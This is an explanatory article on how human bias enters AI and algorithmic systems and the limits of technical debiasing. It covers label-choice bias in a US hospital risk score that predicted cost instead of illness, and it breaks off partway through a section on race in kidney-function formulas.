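# Human bias in AI systems, and the limits of technical debiasing

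## How human bias enters an AI system, and what debiasing does

An AI system is biased when it systematically treats or depicts groups of people differently in ways that people judge unfair or false. Most current systems learn from examples. Developers gather records, such as loan files, captioned photographs or pages of web text, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit those records. Human bias can enter at several points because people made the records, chose which ones to keep and decided what the model should predict. Debiasing is any technical change developers make to the data, training, prompts, model internals or outputs to reduce bias.

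Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the subject to the early days of AI and to Joseph Weizenbaum, who built a pioneering computer system for Bank of America at the start of the 1950s and argued that computerised banking lets large institutions entrench existing hierarchies. In 1996 Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished bias that a computer system inherits from existing institutions, bias from technical constraints, and bias that emerges in use. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at MIT, helped draw public attention to the problem in 2018 with a test of commercial face-analysis products. Mihai's *The Problem with AI Discrimination* gives the error rates as up to 34% for darker-skinned women and about 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

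### Two meanings of the word

In statistics, bias is systematic error, which pushes results in one direction, whereas random errors would cancel out on average. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy for everyone is biased in this sense, but it treats no group worse than another. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) discuss this statistical sense alongside the legal and social ones and argue that it does not cover the full range of risks.

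A system can also be socially biased while being statistically accurate, and this case matters more. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, ask whether an image search for "CEO" should therefore show 5% women. Results at that rate would accurately reflect the business world at the time, but they might still strengthen the idea that a chief executive is a man. Google did raise the share of women in those results. How far to raise it is a value choice, a decision about what is fair or worth pursuing that data alone cannot settle. People who complain of AI bias nearly always mean social bias, so the statistical kind should be called "statistical bias" in full.

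### Where bias gets in

Past human decisions are the oldest source of bias in AI systems. Even a perfectly accurate record of what people did preserves the inequality that shaped their actions. Mihai gives the example of a lending model that rates men as safer borrowers because the old files contain more men who borrowed and repaid.

Samples can also leave people out. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures widely used to train image classifiers, drew about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on it recognised bridegrooms less reliably in pictures from Pakistan or India than in those from North America and Western Europe.

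Bias can also enter through the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The label may differ from what the model's users care about. A police force that wants to predict crime has records of arrests, and arrests depend partly on where officers patrol. Here the arrest is a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. Inputs can be proxies too. A first name usually reveals gender, and a postcode often reveals ethnicity.

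Developers must also choose an objective, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. If the objective is total error and one group supplies few of the examples, mistakes about that group add little to the total, and training does little to remove them. Another choice is the threshold, the score above which the system acts. British police forces search a national database of faces with software that returns possible matches above a set level of confidence. Police chiefs learned from a review in September 2024 that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of fewer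 leads. DESIblitz, citing the Guardian, reports that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

A later evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory (2025) measured the disparity. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives its false match rates at a lower setting as 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The Home Office says it has since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. But while the old one was in service, how biased it was depended on a setting that police chiefs could change, and they knew the downside of changing it.

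Design instructions are rules that developers write by hand. For example, many teams clean web text with a blocklist, which drops any page containing certain words. According to Birhane's entry, such lists have removed text in which LGBTQI+ communities discuss sexual health.

Bias can also enter after release. Designers may test a risk score only as a prediction, and a judge may then interpret it in a way they never examined. A system's outputs can also shape the records used to train its successor. If police patrol the areas a model recommends, for example, the arrests they make there may become part of those records.

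Which fix can work depends on where bias enters the system. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women, because the problem was a lack of data. The other has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates, trained on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. He also collects more women's files, but his model doesn't improve, because the ratings contain the raters' prejudice and every new file adds more of it.

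### Amplification

A model that learns from skewed records sometimes amplifies the skew instead of just reproducing it. Amplification means that the gap between groups is larger in the model's output than in the data or human judgments it learned from.

The classic measurement is from 2017. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to look at a photograph and name the activity and the person doing it. For each activity they computed a bias score, which is simply a share:

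b(cooking, woman) = cooking images with a woman ÷ cooking images with a woman or a man

In the training pictures, 67% of cooks were women and 33% were men. In the model's predictions for new pictures, 84% were women and 16% were men, so the gap grew from about 34 percentage points to 68.

A model can amplify an imbalance in its data simply by aiming for accuracy. Suppose that a picture shows a kitchen and a blurred figure. The model's best guess is "woman", since that is right two times in three. If every figure were blurred, the model would guess "woman" every time, even though a third of the figures were men. Cooking was an extreme case, however. Across all the activities that Zhao and colleagues studied, the majority gender's share rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

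Language models show the effect too. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied OLMo, a model whose developer publishes its training text. Outsiders lack that text for commercial models, so they cannot measure amplification in the strict sense. For each of 220 occupations, the paper measured how far the split between male and female words was from even, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 0.5 (all one gender). The average distance was 0.25 in the training text and 0.35 in what the model wrote.

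In more recent work on image generators, the amount of amplification varied with the model's settings, so a claim that such a model amplifies bias is incomplete without them. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. For *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on deliberately skewed data, such as handwritten digits of which 90% had the background colour assigned to that digit. The same trained model produced the assigned colour less than 90% of the time when it used few steps and more than 90% of the time when it used many. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, for portraits of a lawyer, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. By contrast, Thaler and colleagues found that the settings for generating text made almost no practical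 difference.

Measuring whether a model amplifies bias requires comparing its output with its training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) instead compares pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the workforce. It reports that 82% of American social workers are women, against 22% in the pictures, and calls the difference an amplification gap. If the training pictures already showed mostly male social workers, the model copied a bias and did not enlarge it. Roos and colleagues make this objection to earlier work of the same design. A copied bias suggests repairing the data, while an enlarged one suggests changing the training or the settings.

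In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a web collection of some 400 million captioned images. For more than two thousand words for social roles, they compared how often each word appeared with pictures of women with how strongly models trained on this or similar data linked the word to women. A linear relationship between the two measures accounted for roughly 60 to 70% of the variation in the models' gender bias, so most of the pattern follows the data. This does not rule out amplification, because the relationship could fit just as well if the models exaggerated the bias in the data.

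### Measuring fairness in decisions

There are several competing measures of fairness for systems that select or flag people, and they differ mainly in which group of people is the denominator. For example, a tool might flag people for extra screening for a disease. Of 100 people, 40 have the disease. The tool flags 30, of whom 20 have it, so it wrongly flags 10 people, misses 20 who have the disease and correctly leaves 50 unflagged.

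| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people with the disease, by everyone | 40/100 = 40% |
| Selection rate | people flagged, by everyone | 30/100 = 30% |
| False positive rate | people wrongly flagged, by people without the disease | 10/60 = about 17% |
| False positive share | people wrongly flagged, by everyone | 10/100 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | people wrongly flagged, by people flagged | 10/30 = about 33% |

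The same ten mistakes can give an error rate of 10%, 17% or 33%, depending on the total they are divided by. A healthy person who wants to know the chance of being sent for a needless test needs the false positive rate, while someone who has just been flagged needs the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged people who don't have the disease. Base rates are calculated from records, so if doctors miss the disease more often in one group, that group's recorded base rate is too low.

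To check for bias, an auditor computes a measure separately for each group and compares the results. Demographic parity means that selection rates are equal across groups. Equality of opportunity means that the tool finds the same proportion of people with the outcome in every group; in the example, it finds 20 of 40, or half. Other definitions compare individuals and require similar people to receive similar results, so someone has to decide what makes two people similar.

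Calibration concerns the scores a tool gives before anyone applies a threshold. A tool is calibrated across groups if a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group. If 30% of women with a score of six have the disease, then 30% of men with that score should have it too. The table cannot show this because it records only who received a flag. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both calibration and equal error rates, even though both seem like minimum requirements.

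### The families of debiasing

For systems that predict or classify, developers can intervene before, during or after training.

Developers can try to reduce bias before training by changing the data. They can collect more examples from an underrepresented group, or duplicate or drop existing examples. They can also reweight the data, giving some examples more influence than others so that group and outcome are no longer linked.

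Debiasing during training changes the model's objective. The usual method adds a penalty for the gap between groups, so that the model minimises error plus some multiple of the gap. Somebody has to choose that multiple, which determines how much accuracy to give up for equality. A variant called adversarial training trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's internal numbers, and rewards the first model when the prediction is wrong.

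Some debiasing methods adjust a model's outputs after training, for instance by using a different threshold for each group. Zhao and colleagues tried a method of this kind on their photographs. Their program made predictions for the whole test set, checked the ratio of men to women for each activity, lowered the scores of whichever gender it had over-predicted, and repeated the cycle up to a hundred times. The aim was to bring each ratio within five percentage points of the ratio in the training pictures. Average amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and by 47.5% in a second task about objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Men rose from 16% to 20% of the predicted cooks, whereas matching the training pictures would have meant about 33%. The algorithm could equally have been given an even split as its target, but it would then have given more wrong answers about who was in the picture.

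Generative models, which write text or make pictures, need other tools, because they produce no single score to adjust. The most common is tuning. A language model first learns to continue enormous amounts of text, which is called pre-training. In post-training, developers then tune it on chosen examples and preferences. Thaler and colleagues found that tuning reduced OLMo's average distance from an even split between men and women from 0.35 to 0.21 in one version and 0.25 in another. This measure ignores the direction of the skew. The training text also averaged 0.25, but it favoured men in all but 28 of the 220 occupations, while the second tuned version over-represented women in most of them.

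In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed the shift stage by stage in OLMo 3, a later model in the same family. They gave the model an occupation and a level of education, asked for a short story about the person, and recorded which gender the model assumed. Each of three tuning stages raised the odds of a female character, to 2.31 times those of the untuned model after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Tuning raised the share of women across occupations but did not level the differences between them, so the untuned model's occupational stereotypes persisted. Female words outnumbered male ones in the first stage's data by only 7.7%, which the researchers considered too little to explain the effect.

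Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, reach a compatible result with a different test. They measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, such as a sentence that calls the people of a country lazy rather than diligent. In one small model, this preference rose most sharply within the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was still acquiring basic language ability, and later stages barely changed it. They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training.

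That may be right, but their own experiments show how hard it would be to do. They compared 25 models that differed only in the mixture of training text. Leaving out text from Reddit, a discussion site, brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests but moved the race scores up on one and down on the other. One filter for text quality increased measured bias in one collection of text and decreased it in another. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, describes this gap in knowledge as an open problem. For example, nobody can yet say what share of women the training data should contain if a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they work in it.

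Changing the prompt takes fewer resources. A developer can add an instruction, such as telling a captioning model not to assign a gender when the picture leaves it unclear, or put worked examples before the request. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found that changing the gender of the people in the examples substantially changed bias in image captions but had essentially no effect on bias in answers to questions about images. The usual scores for caption quality barely changed, so a team that watches only those scores would miss an increase or decrease in bias.

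Developers can also edit a model's internal activity. A model represents a picture as a long list of numbers. By comparing thousands of pictures of men with matching pictures of women, developers can find a direction in those numbers that tracks gender and subtract it. *BioPro* (2025) uses 5,000 such pairs and tries to remove gender only where the picture leaves it unclear. Its metric penalises gendered words in captions of ambiguous pictures and, equally, any change in how often they appear where the gender is plain. Without the second penalty, a captioner that called everyone "person" would pass. Earlier edits of this kind had discouraging results. Birhane's entry cites 2019 work which found that debiasing word embeddings, the lists of numbers earlier language systems used to represent words, mostly hid the gender associations and left them recoverable.

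### Why deleting race or gender is not enough

Withholding a protected attribute such as gender, the obvious remedy, leaves in place other inputs that carry the same information. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) gave a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, short biographies and asked for the person's occupation, changing only the first name. The model tended to miss that a biography described a pastor when the name was strongly feminine, and a dietitian when the name was masculine. Removing the name would still leave other signals of gender, such as a women's college or a career break. The text used to train a language model also has no separate gender field to remove.

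Deleting the protected attribute also does not correct skewed labels. If loan officers used to refuse women they would have accepted had they been men, a model without access to gender still learns to reproduce those refusals from other details in the files that distinguish those women. Sometimes the model should use the attribute. Suresh and Guttag contrast hiring, where the law may forbid its use, with medicine, where the same condition can present and progress differently in women and men.

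The last difficulty is practical, because an organisation must know who belongs to which group to compare groups on any measure in the table, set separate thresholds or reweight a data set. If it deletes this information everywhere, it can no longer tell whether its system is biased. Girrbach and colleagues studied web images that came without such labels, so they had to train classifiers to guess the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million figures before they could measure anything. On a sample of 648 images, two human annotators agreed with each other about race or ethnicity only slightly more often than they agreed with the classifier.

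## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use risk scores to decide which patients get extra help. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people there each year. One widely used score was biased against Black patients even though its developer had kept race out of the inputs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) traced the bias to one decision, the choice of label. They could do this because they had the inputs, the scores, the label and the patients' later medical records, while outsiders who study commercial software usually have to infer how it works from its outputs.

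### How the hospital used the score

Hospitals used the score to help select patients for high-risk care management programmes. These give patients with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, in the hope of catching problems before they become emergencies. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. Ideally, a hospital would pick the patients the programme would help most, but that requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without it. Hospitals instead assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they only have to predict who those patients will be.

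The algorithm made its prediction from a year of insurance claims. The inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For each patient above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor some background from the patient's records and asked the doctor to consider whether the programme would help.

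The researchers studied this hospital's primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. All of them had commercial insurance or Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers older people, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the differences described below.

### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was calibrated for health, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score would be equally sick on average. They measured sickness mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, that a patient had in the year the score was meant to predict.

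The algorithm failed by this measure because Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification for extra care began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

A count of recorded conditions leaves out illness that doctors missed, so the team also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgment. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. The difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a difference of about 30% in death rates, according to earlier research the paper cites.

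The researchers simulated a fairer selection process to estimate how this affected places in the programme. They compared a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, repeating this until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

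The 46.5% figure measures the size of the problem under perfect knowledge, not what a repaired algorithm would deliver. The simulation compared people by the illnesses they turned out to have, which no algorithm can predict perfectly a year ahead. When the same team trained real alternatives, the best reached 26.7%.

### Why a standard check passed

An auditor who compared the scores with the label, a patient's total medical spending in the following year, would have found almost nothing wrong. The score was calibrated for cost in both groups, so at any given score Black and white patients went on to cost roughly the same. At the median score, spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

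A check on selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the people above the automatic threshold, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than white patients. Someone checking for demographic parity might have concluded that it favoured them. But Black patients in the sample were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and their average score was only slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th.

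The bias arose because Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients. The average difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients also had lower spending on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

A simplified model shows why an accurate prediction of cost had to be biased about health. Suppose that a patient's yearly cost starts at a fixed amount *a* and rises by *b* with each chronic condition, and that a Black patient costs *d* less than a white patient with the same number of conditions:

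cost of a white patient = a + b × conditions

cost of a Black patient = a + b × conditions − d

A perfect predictor of cost gives two patients the same score when their costs are equal. If we set the two costs equal and rearrange, we get:

Black patient's conditions − white patient's conditions = d ÷ b

If *d*, the difference in spending between equally sick white and Black patients, is $1,801 and each condition adds $1,800, then a Black patient needs one more condition than a white patient to get the same score. Costs do not really rise in a straight line, but Black patients will still have to be sicker to get the same score as long as sicker people cost more and hospitals spend less on equally sick Black patients. A better cost model cannot close this gap in illness, because *d* is a real difference in spending that an accurate model would also predict. Withholding race does not help either,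 since past spending already reflects the difference in care.

Obermeyer and colleagues name several causes, supported by earlier research, that could explain why insured patients with the same illnesses receive different amounts of care, though they did not measure them. Poorer patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work. Some doctors perceive Black patients differently, for instance in how much pain they can tolerate, and some Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust the health system. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to a white doctor. Scholars had known for at least two decades that spending on Black patients was lower at the same level of need, so the flaw in the label was predictable.

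### Label-choice bias

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such tools, calls this problem label-choice bias. It distinguishes the ideal target, which is what the decision-maker needs to know, from the actual target, which is the variable the model predicts. Here the ideal target was the need for care and the actual target was spending. Developers need a proxy because no data set records future health needs.

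Automated checks can show that a model predicts its actual target badly for some group, but not that the target is the wrong one, because that depends on what people want the prediction for. The playbook's recommended test therefore starts with a person writing down the ideal target. An analyst then finds the best available measures of it and plots them against the model's score, with a separate line for each group. If the lines differ, people in different groups with the same score have different needs.

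The playbook, which draws on work with dozens of organisations, reports that wrong targets are far more common than poor accuracy on the right ones. This claim rests on experience rather than a survey, but the examples are persuasive. A common emergency-room triage scale relies partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use, which varies with race and insurance among equally urgent cases. Clinics use past absences to predict who will miss an appointment, including absences of patients who had no way to get there.

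Sometimes the better label is missing for the patients it is most important to find. One organisation wanted to identify people with poorly controlled diabetes, but it had blood sugar results only for those whose doctors had ordered the test. Treating everyone else as healthy would have missed people with little access to doctors. The organisation instead trained its model only on tested patients, applied it to everyone and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest predicted risk. Choosing a different label was not enough, because the organisation also had to collect the missing results.

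### What changing the label achieved

To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method for each and excluding race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores.

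| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom row. The paper describes the models' predictive performance as similar, which is fair for avoidable costs but slightly overstates the similarity for the other outcomes. If a manager who wanted to find the most expensive patients switched from predicting costs to predicting chronic conditions, the top group's share of all costs would fall from 16.5% to 12.1%.

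Care management works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases some other spending, such as primary care, so total cost is a poor measure of what the programme can save. The model trained on chronic conditions predicted avoidable costs almost as well as the model trained on total cost. The model trained on avoidable costs predicted them better than both and also raised the Black share to 21%. Even a hospital that cared only about saving money therefore had a reason to stop using total cost as the label.

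Developers had practical reasons for choosing total cost. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, 2019) that it summarises a person's health needs efficiently, is available in many data sets and requires no cleaning. The industry also judged algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body for specialists in insurance risk, applied that measure when it compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one. An algorithm that predicted illness instead would probably have done worse in that comparison.

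Another technical remedy, besides changing the label, is to remove inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted future cost. The larger used 150 inputs, covering current health, past spending and demographic details, including race. The smaller used only the 128 inputs about current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

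Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses, but one spent more last year. The difference may partly reflect better access to care, which will probably continue. Past spending therefore helps to predict future spending, but using it pushes patients with poor access down the list. Although more information usually improves a prediction, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that a linear model should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, that input is related to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other.

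The remedy is most useful when nobody can measure the true outcome well enough to train on it. But then nobody can fully check whether the condition holds either, so developers must rely on assumptions about how the proxy came to differ from the truth. In the hospital's case, a measure of illness was available, and training on it was the more obvious fix. The comparison also changed several inputs at once, and the commercial algorithm already excluded race, so the experiment does not show how much that product would have gained from dropping past spending alone.

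Researchers have also made some progress in automating the choice of label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests a tool called AEquity on the same case. The tool compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions to find the least biased label, using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. Using so little data could make an audit much cheaper. But the tool only ranks the labels it is given and will not detect that the right one is missing. In this case, people had already supplied the three candidates, and Obermeyer's work had already identified illness as what the label should capture.

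### What doctors corrected

Doctors saw information about their patients and could recommend those whom the algorithm had scored too low. If they had done so often, the bias in the score might have had little effect.

They corrected very little of it. The patients who enrolled, about 1.3% of the sample, were 19.2% Black. The researchers compared this with a simulation that enrolled the same number of people from each score band but chose them at random within the band. The simulated group was 18.3% Black. The difference of 0.9 percentage points was not statistically significant (P = 0.83), so the data are compatible with no correction.

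In another simulation, the researchers again kept the number of enrolments in each score band, but within each band they chose the patients their own model predicted to be sickest. The Black share rose to 26.9%. These patients accounted for 6.4% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.3% for the patients who actually enrolled and 3.4% for the random draw. By this measure, the patients who actually enrolled were no sicker than patients picked at random from those with similar scores.

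This is an imperfect test of doctors' judgment. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended and whether their insurance had been continuous, and doctors may have considered things missing from the records, such as whether a patient seemed likely to take part. Still, the hospital could not rely on its doctors to correct the score's errors. A doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot easily notice that Black patients are sicker on average than white patients with the same score, because the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of records.

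### The repair and its aftermath

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores.

The two sides then tried to fix the algorithm. They kept the sample, the inputs and the training process, left race out as before, and replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758.

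This is a large effect for such a simple change, and it appeared in the company's own data on millions of people. But the figure comes from a test of a new model, and does not show that hospitals installed it or that patients became healthier. The measure of success was also closely related to the new label, because a model trained partly to predict health should leave smaller gaps in health. Obermeyer's team continued the work without pay, aiming to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

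Officials soon named the product, which the paper had not identified. On 25 October 2019, the day the paper was published, New York's health commissioner and superintendent of financial services wrote to UnitedHealth Group, a large insurer. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that they told the company to show that its Impact Pro algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. In a statement for a Senate hearing, Wyden (2024), who then chaired the Senate Finance Committee, identified the developer as Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, and complained about a lack of oversight.

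Five years after the study, Obermeyer (2024) said in his written testimony for the same hearing, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He told the senators that it was unclear whether the company still marketed the original product, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*.

Obermeyer also complained that developers often sell a prediction of cost as a prediction of "health risks" or "health needs", so a hospital that buys such a product may not know to look for a labelling problem. He proposed that public programmes such as Medicare should pay for an algorithm only if its developer states plainly what the algorithm predicts, and that evaluators should test its accuracy on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. Evaluators would not need to see inside the model, so developers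 could keep their trade secrets. Obermeyer has an interest in this kind of testing because he co-founded a company that offers it for free, but the proposal would have directly exposed the mismatch between cost and need.

In June 2026 he discussed how far the industry had come since 2019 in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the health-policy organisation KFF. According to KFF's summary, AI can analyse data very precisely, but the context around the data determines whether the result is useful and fair. The original algorithm, for example, predicted spending accurately when the hospital needed to know about illness.

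This is one of the best cases for the view that biased algorithms are easier to repair than biased people. Unequal care had persisted through decades of research, and doctors who could override the score left its racial pattern almost unchanged. In a test, changing the label the algorithm was trained to predict removed most of the measured bias, without any special fairness method. Obermeyer told Scientific American that "humans are biased, too" and that the study's purpose was to show where the problem lay and how to fix it.

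People who doubt that technical fixes are enough can point out that, before anyone retrained the model, somebody had to decide that the programme was for people who were sick rather than people who were expensive. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's original choice to predict cost reasonable, because one aim of the programme was to reduce costs. Even the repaired label combined health with cost, so someone had to decide how much each should count. A hospital can use the table of alternative labels to see what it would gain and lose with each one, but it still has to decide what it wants the programme to do.

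## Race in kidney formulas and medical image models

The hospital risk score was biased even though it left out race, because its developers used cost as a proxy for illness. The formulas that American doctors used for two decades to estimate kidney function did include race, and they raised the estimate for every Black patient. Kidney specialists recommended a version without race in 2021, and the transplant system then tried to restore the waiting time patients had lost. Choosing whether to include race is less simple with medical images, because a model can detect a patient's race from an X-ray that isn't labeled with it.

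### How the formula used race

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, adjusted for body size. To measure it directly, a clinic injects a substance that the kidneys remove and tracks how fast it disappears. This is complicated and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. But creatinine also varies with factors unrelated to the kidneys, such as muscle mass, and the estimating equations are designed to adjust for this.

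The 2009 equation came from a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration. It is a statistical model that the group fitted to data on people whose GFR researchers had measured directly, much as developers fit larger AI systems to records, but it is small enough to print on one line. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it reads:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

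*Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, from the US government's kidney institute (NIDDK), lists the same multiplier. An earlier equation, from 1999, raised Black patients' results by 21%.

A 60-year-old white man with a creatinine level of about 3.5 has an estimated GFR of about 18. For a Black man of the same age with the same creatinine level, the formula multiplies that estimate by 1.159, giving 20.9. American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR is 20 or less, so only the white man qualifies. The Black man has to wait until his kidneys deteriorate to a level that would give a white man an estimate of 17.3.

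### The dispute over the multiplier

The argument for the multiplier was that it made estimates more accurate. In the data behind the 2009 equation, Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average than other participants of the same age, sex and creatinine level. An equation that ignores this difference will make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are. That can also harm patients, because doctors avoid some medicines when GFR is low and may diagnose a healthy person with kidney disease.

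*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues from calibration that an estimate of 75 under the 2009 equation corresponded to essentially the same measured GFR in Black and non-Black patients, while under the race-free replacement it does not. This slightly overstates the 2009 equation's calibration, since later testing found a small gap between the groups, but the replacement's gap is more than twice as large.

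Critics replied that race is a crude variable for a formula. The equation classified everyone as Black or non-Black, with no category for people of mixed ancestry, and it applied a multiplier derived mainly from African Americans to anyone a clinic recorded as Black. *Performance of glomerular filtration rate estimation equations in Congolese healthy adults* shows that the multiplier can make estimates much worse outside the United States. In 93 healthy people in Kinshasa, measured GFR averaged 92.0. The older equation's estimates averaged 105.5 with the multiplier and 87.2 without it, so the multiplier made the error in the average almost three times as large. The sample was small and included only healthy people, so it doesn't show how the multiplier performs in American kidney patients, but it is evidence against the idea that the multiplier is accurate for Black people in general.

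In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call the usual explanation for the multiplier, that Black people have more muscle, a misconception without evidence behind it. The statistical difference is harder to dismiss. In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu and colleagues (2021) accounted for many other influences on creatinine and still found that estimates without race or genetic ancestry were systematically wrong. Race was therefore acting as a proxy for something nobody had managed to measure. When the researchers estimated GFR from cystatin C, a protein in the blood, they no longer needed race.

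The other objection was that an estimate that is too high delays diagnosis, referral to a specialist and a place on the transplant list. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to suffer kidney failure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), and less likely to get a transplant when they need one. Someone could accept every measurement in favour of the multiplier and still think that, for this group, an error that delays treatment is worse than one that brings it forward.

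### What the race-free equation changed

In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Some hospitals had already deleted the race multiplier from the old equation. The new equation's developers instead refitted the model to the same data without the race variable, which produced one compromise curve for everybody.

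They tested both approaches on 4,050 other people with measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error for each group, in millilitres per minute.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
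| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |
| 2012, cystatin C alone | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low |

With the multiplier, the two groups' errors differed by 3.2. Deleting it widened the difference to 7.6. Refitting the equation also gave a difference of 7.6, but split the error between the groups, so that Black patients' estimates were too low by about as much as everyone else's were too high.

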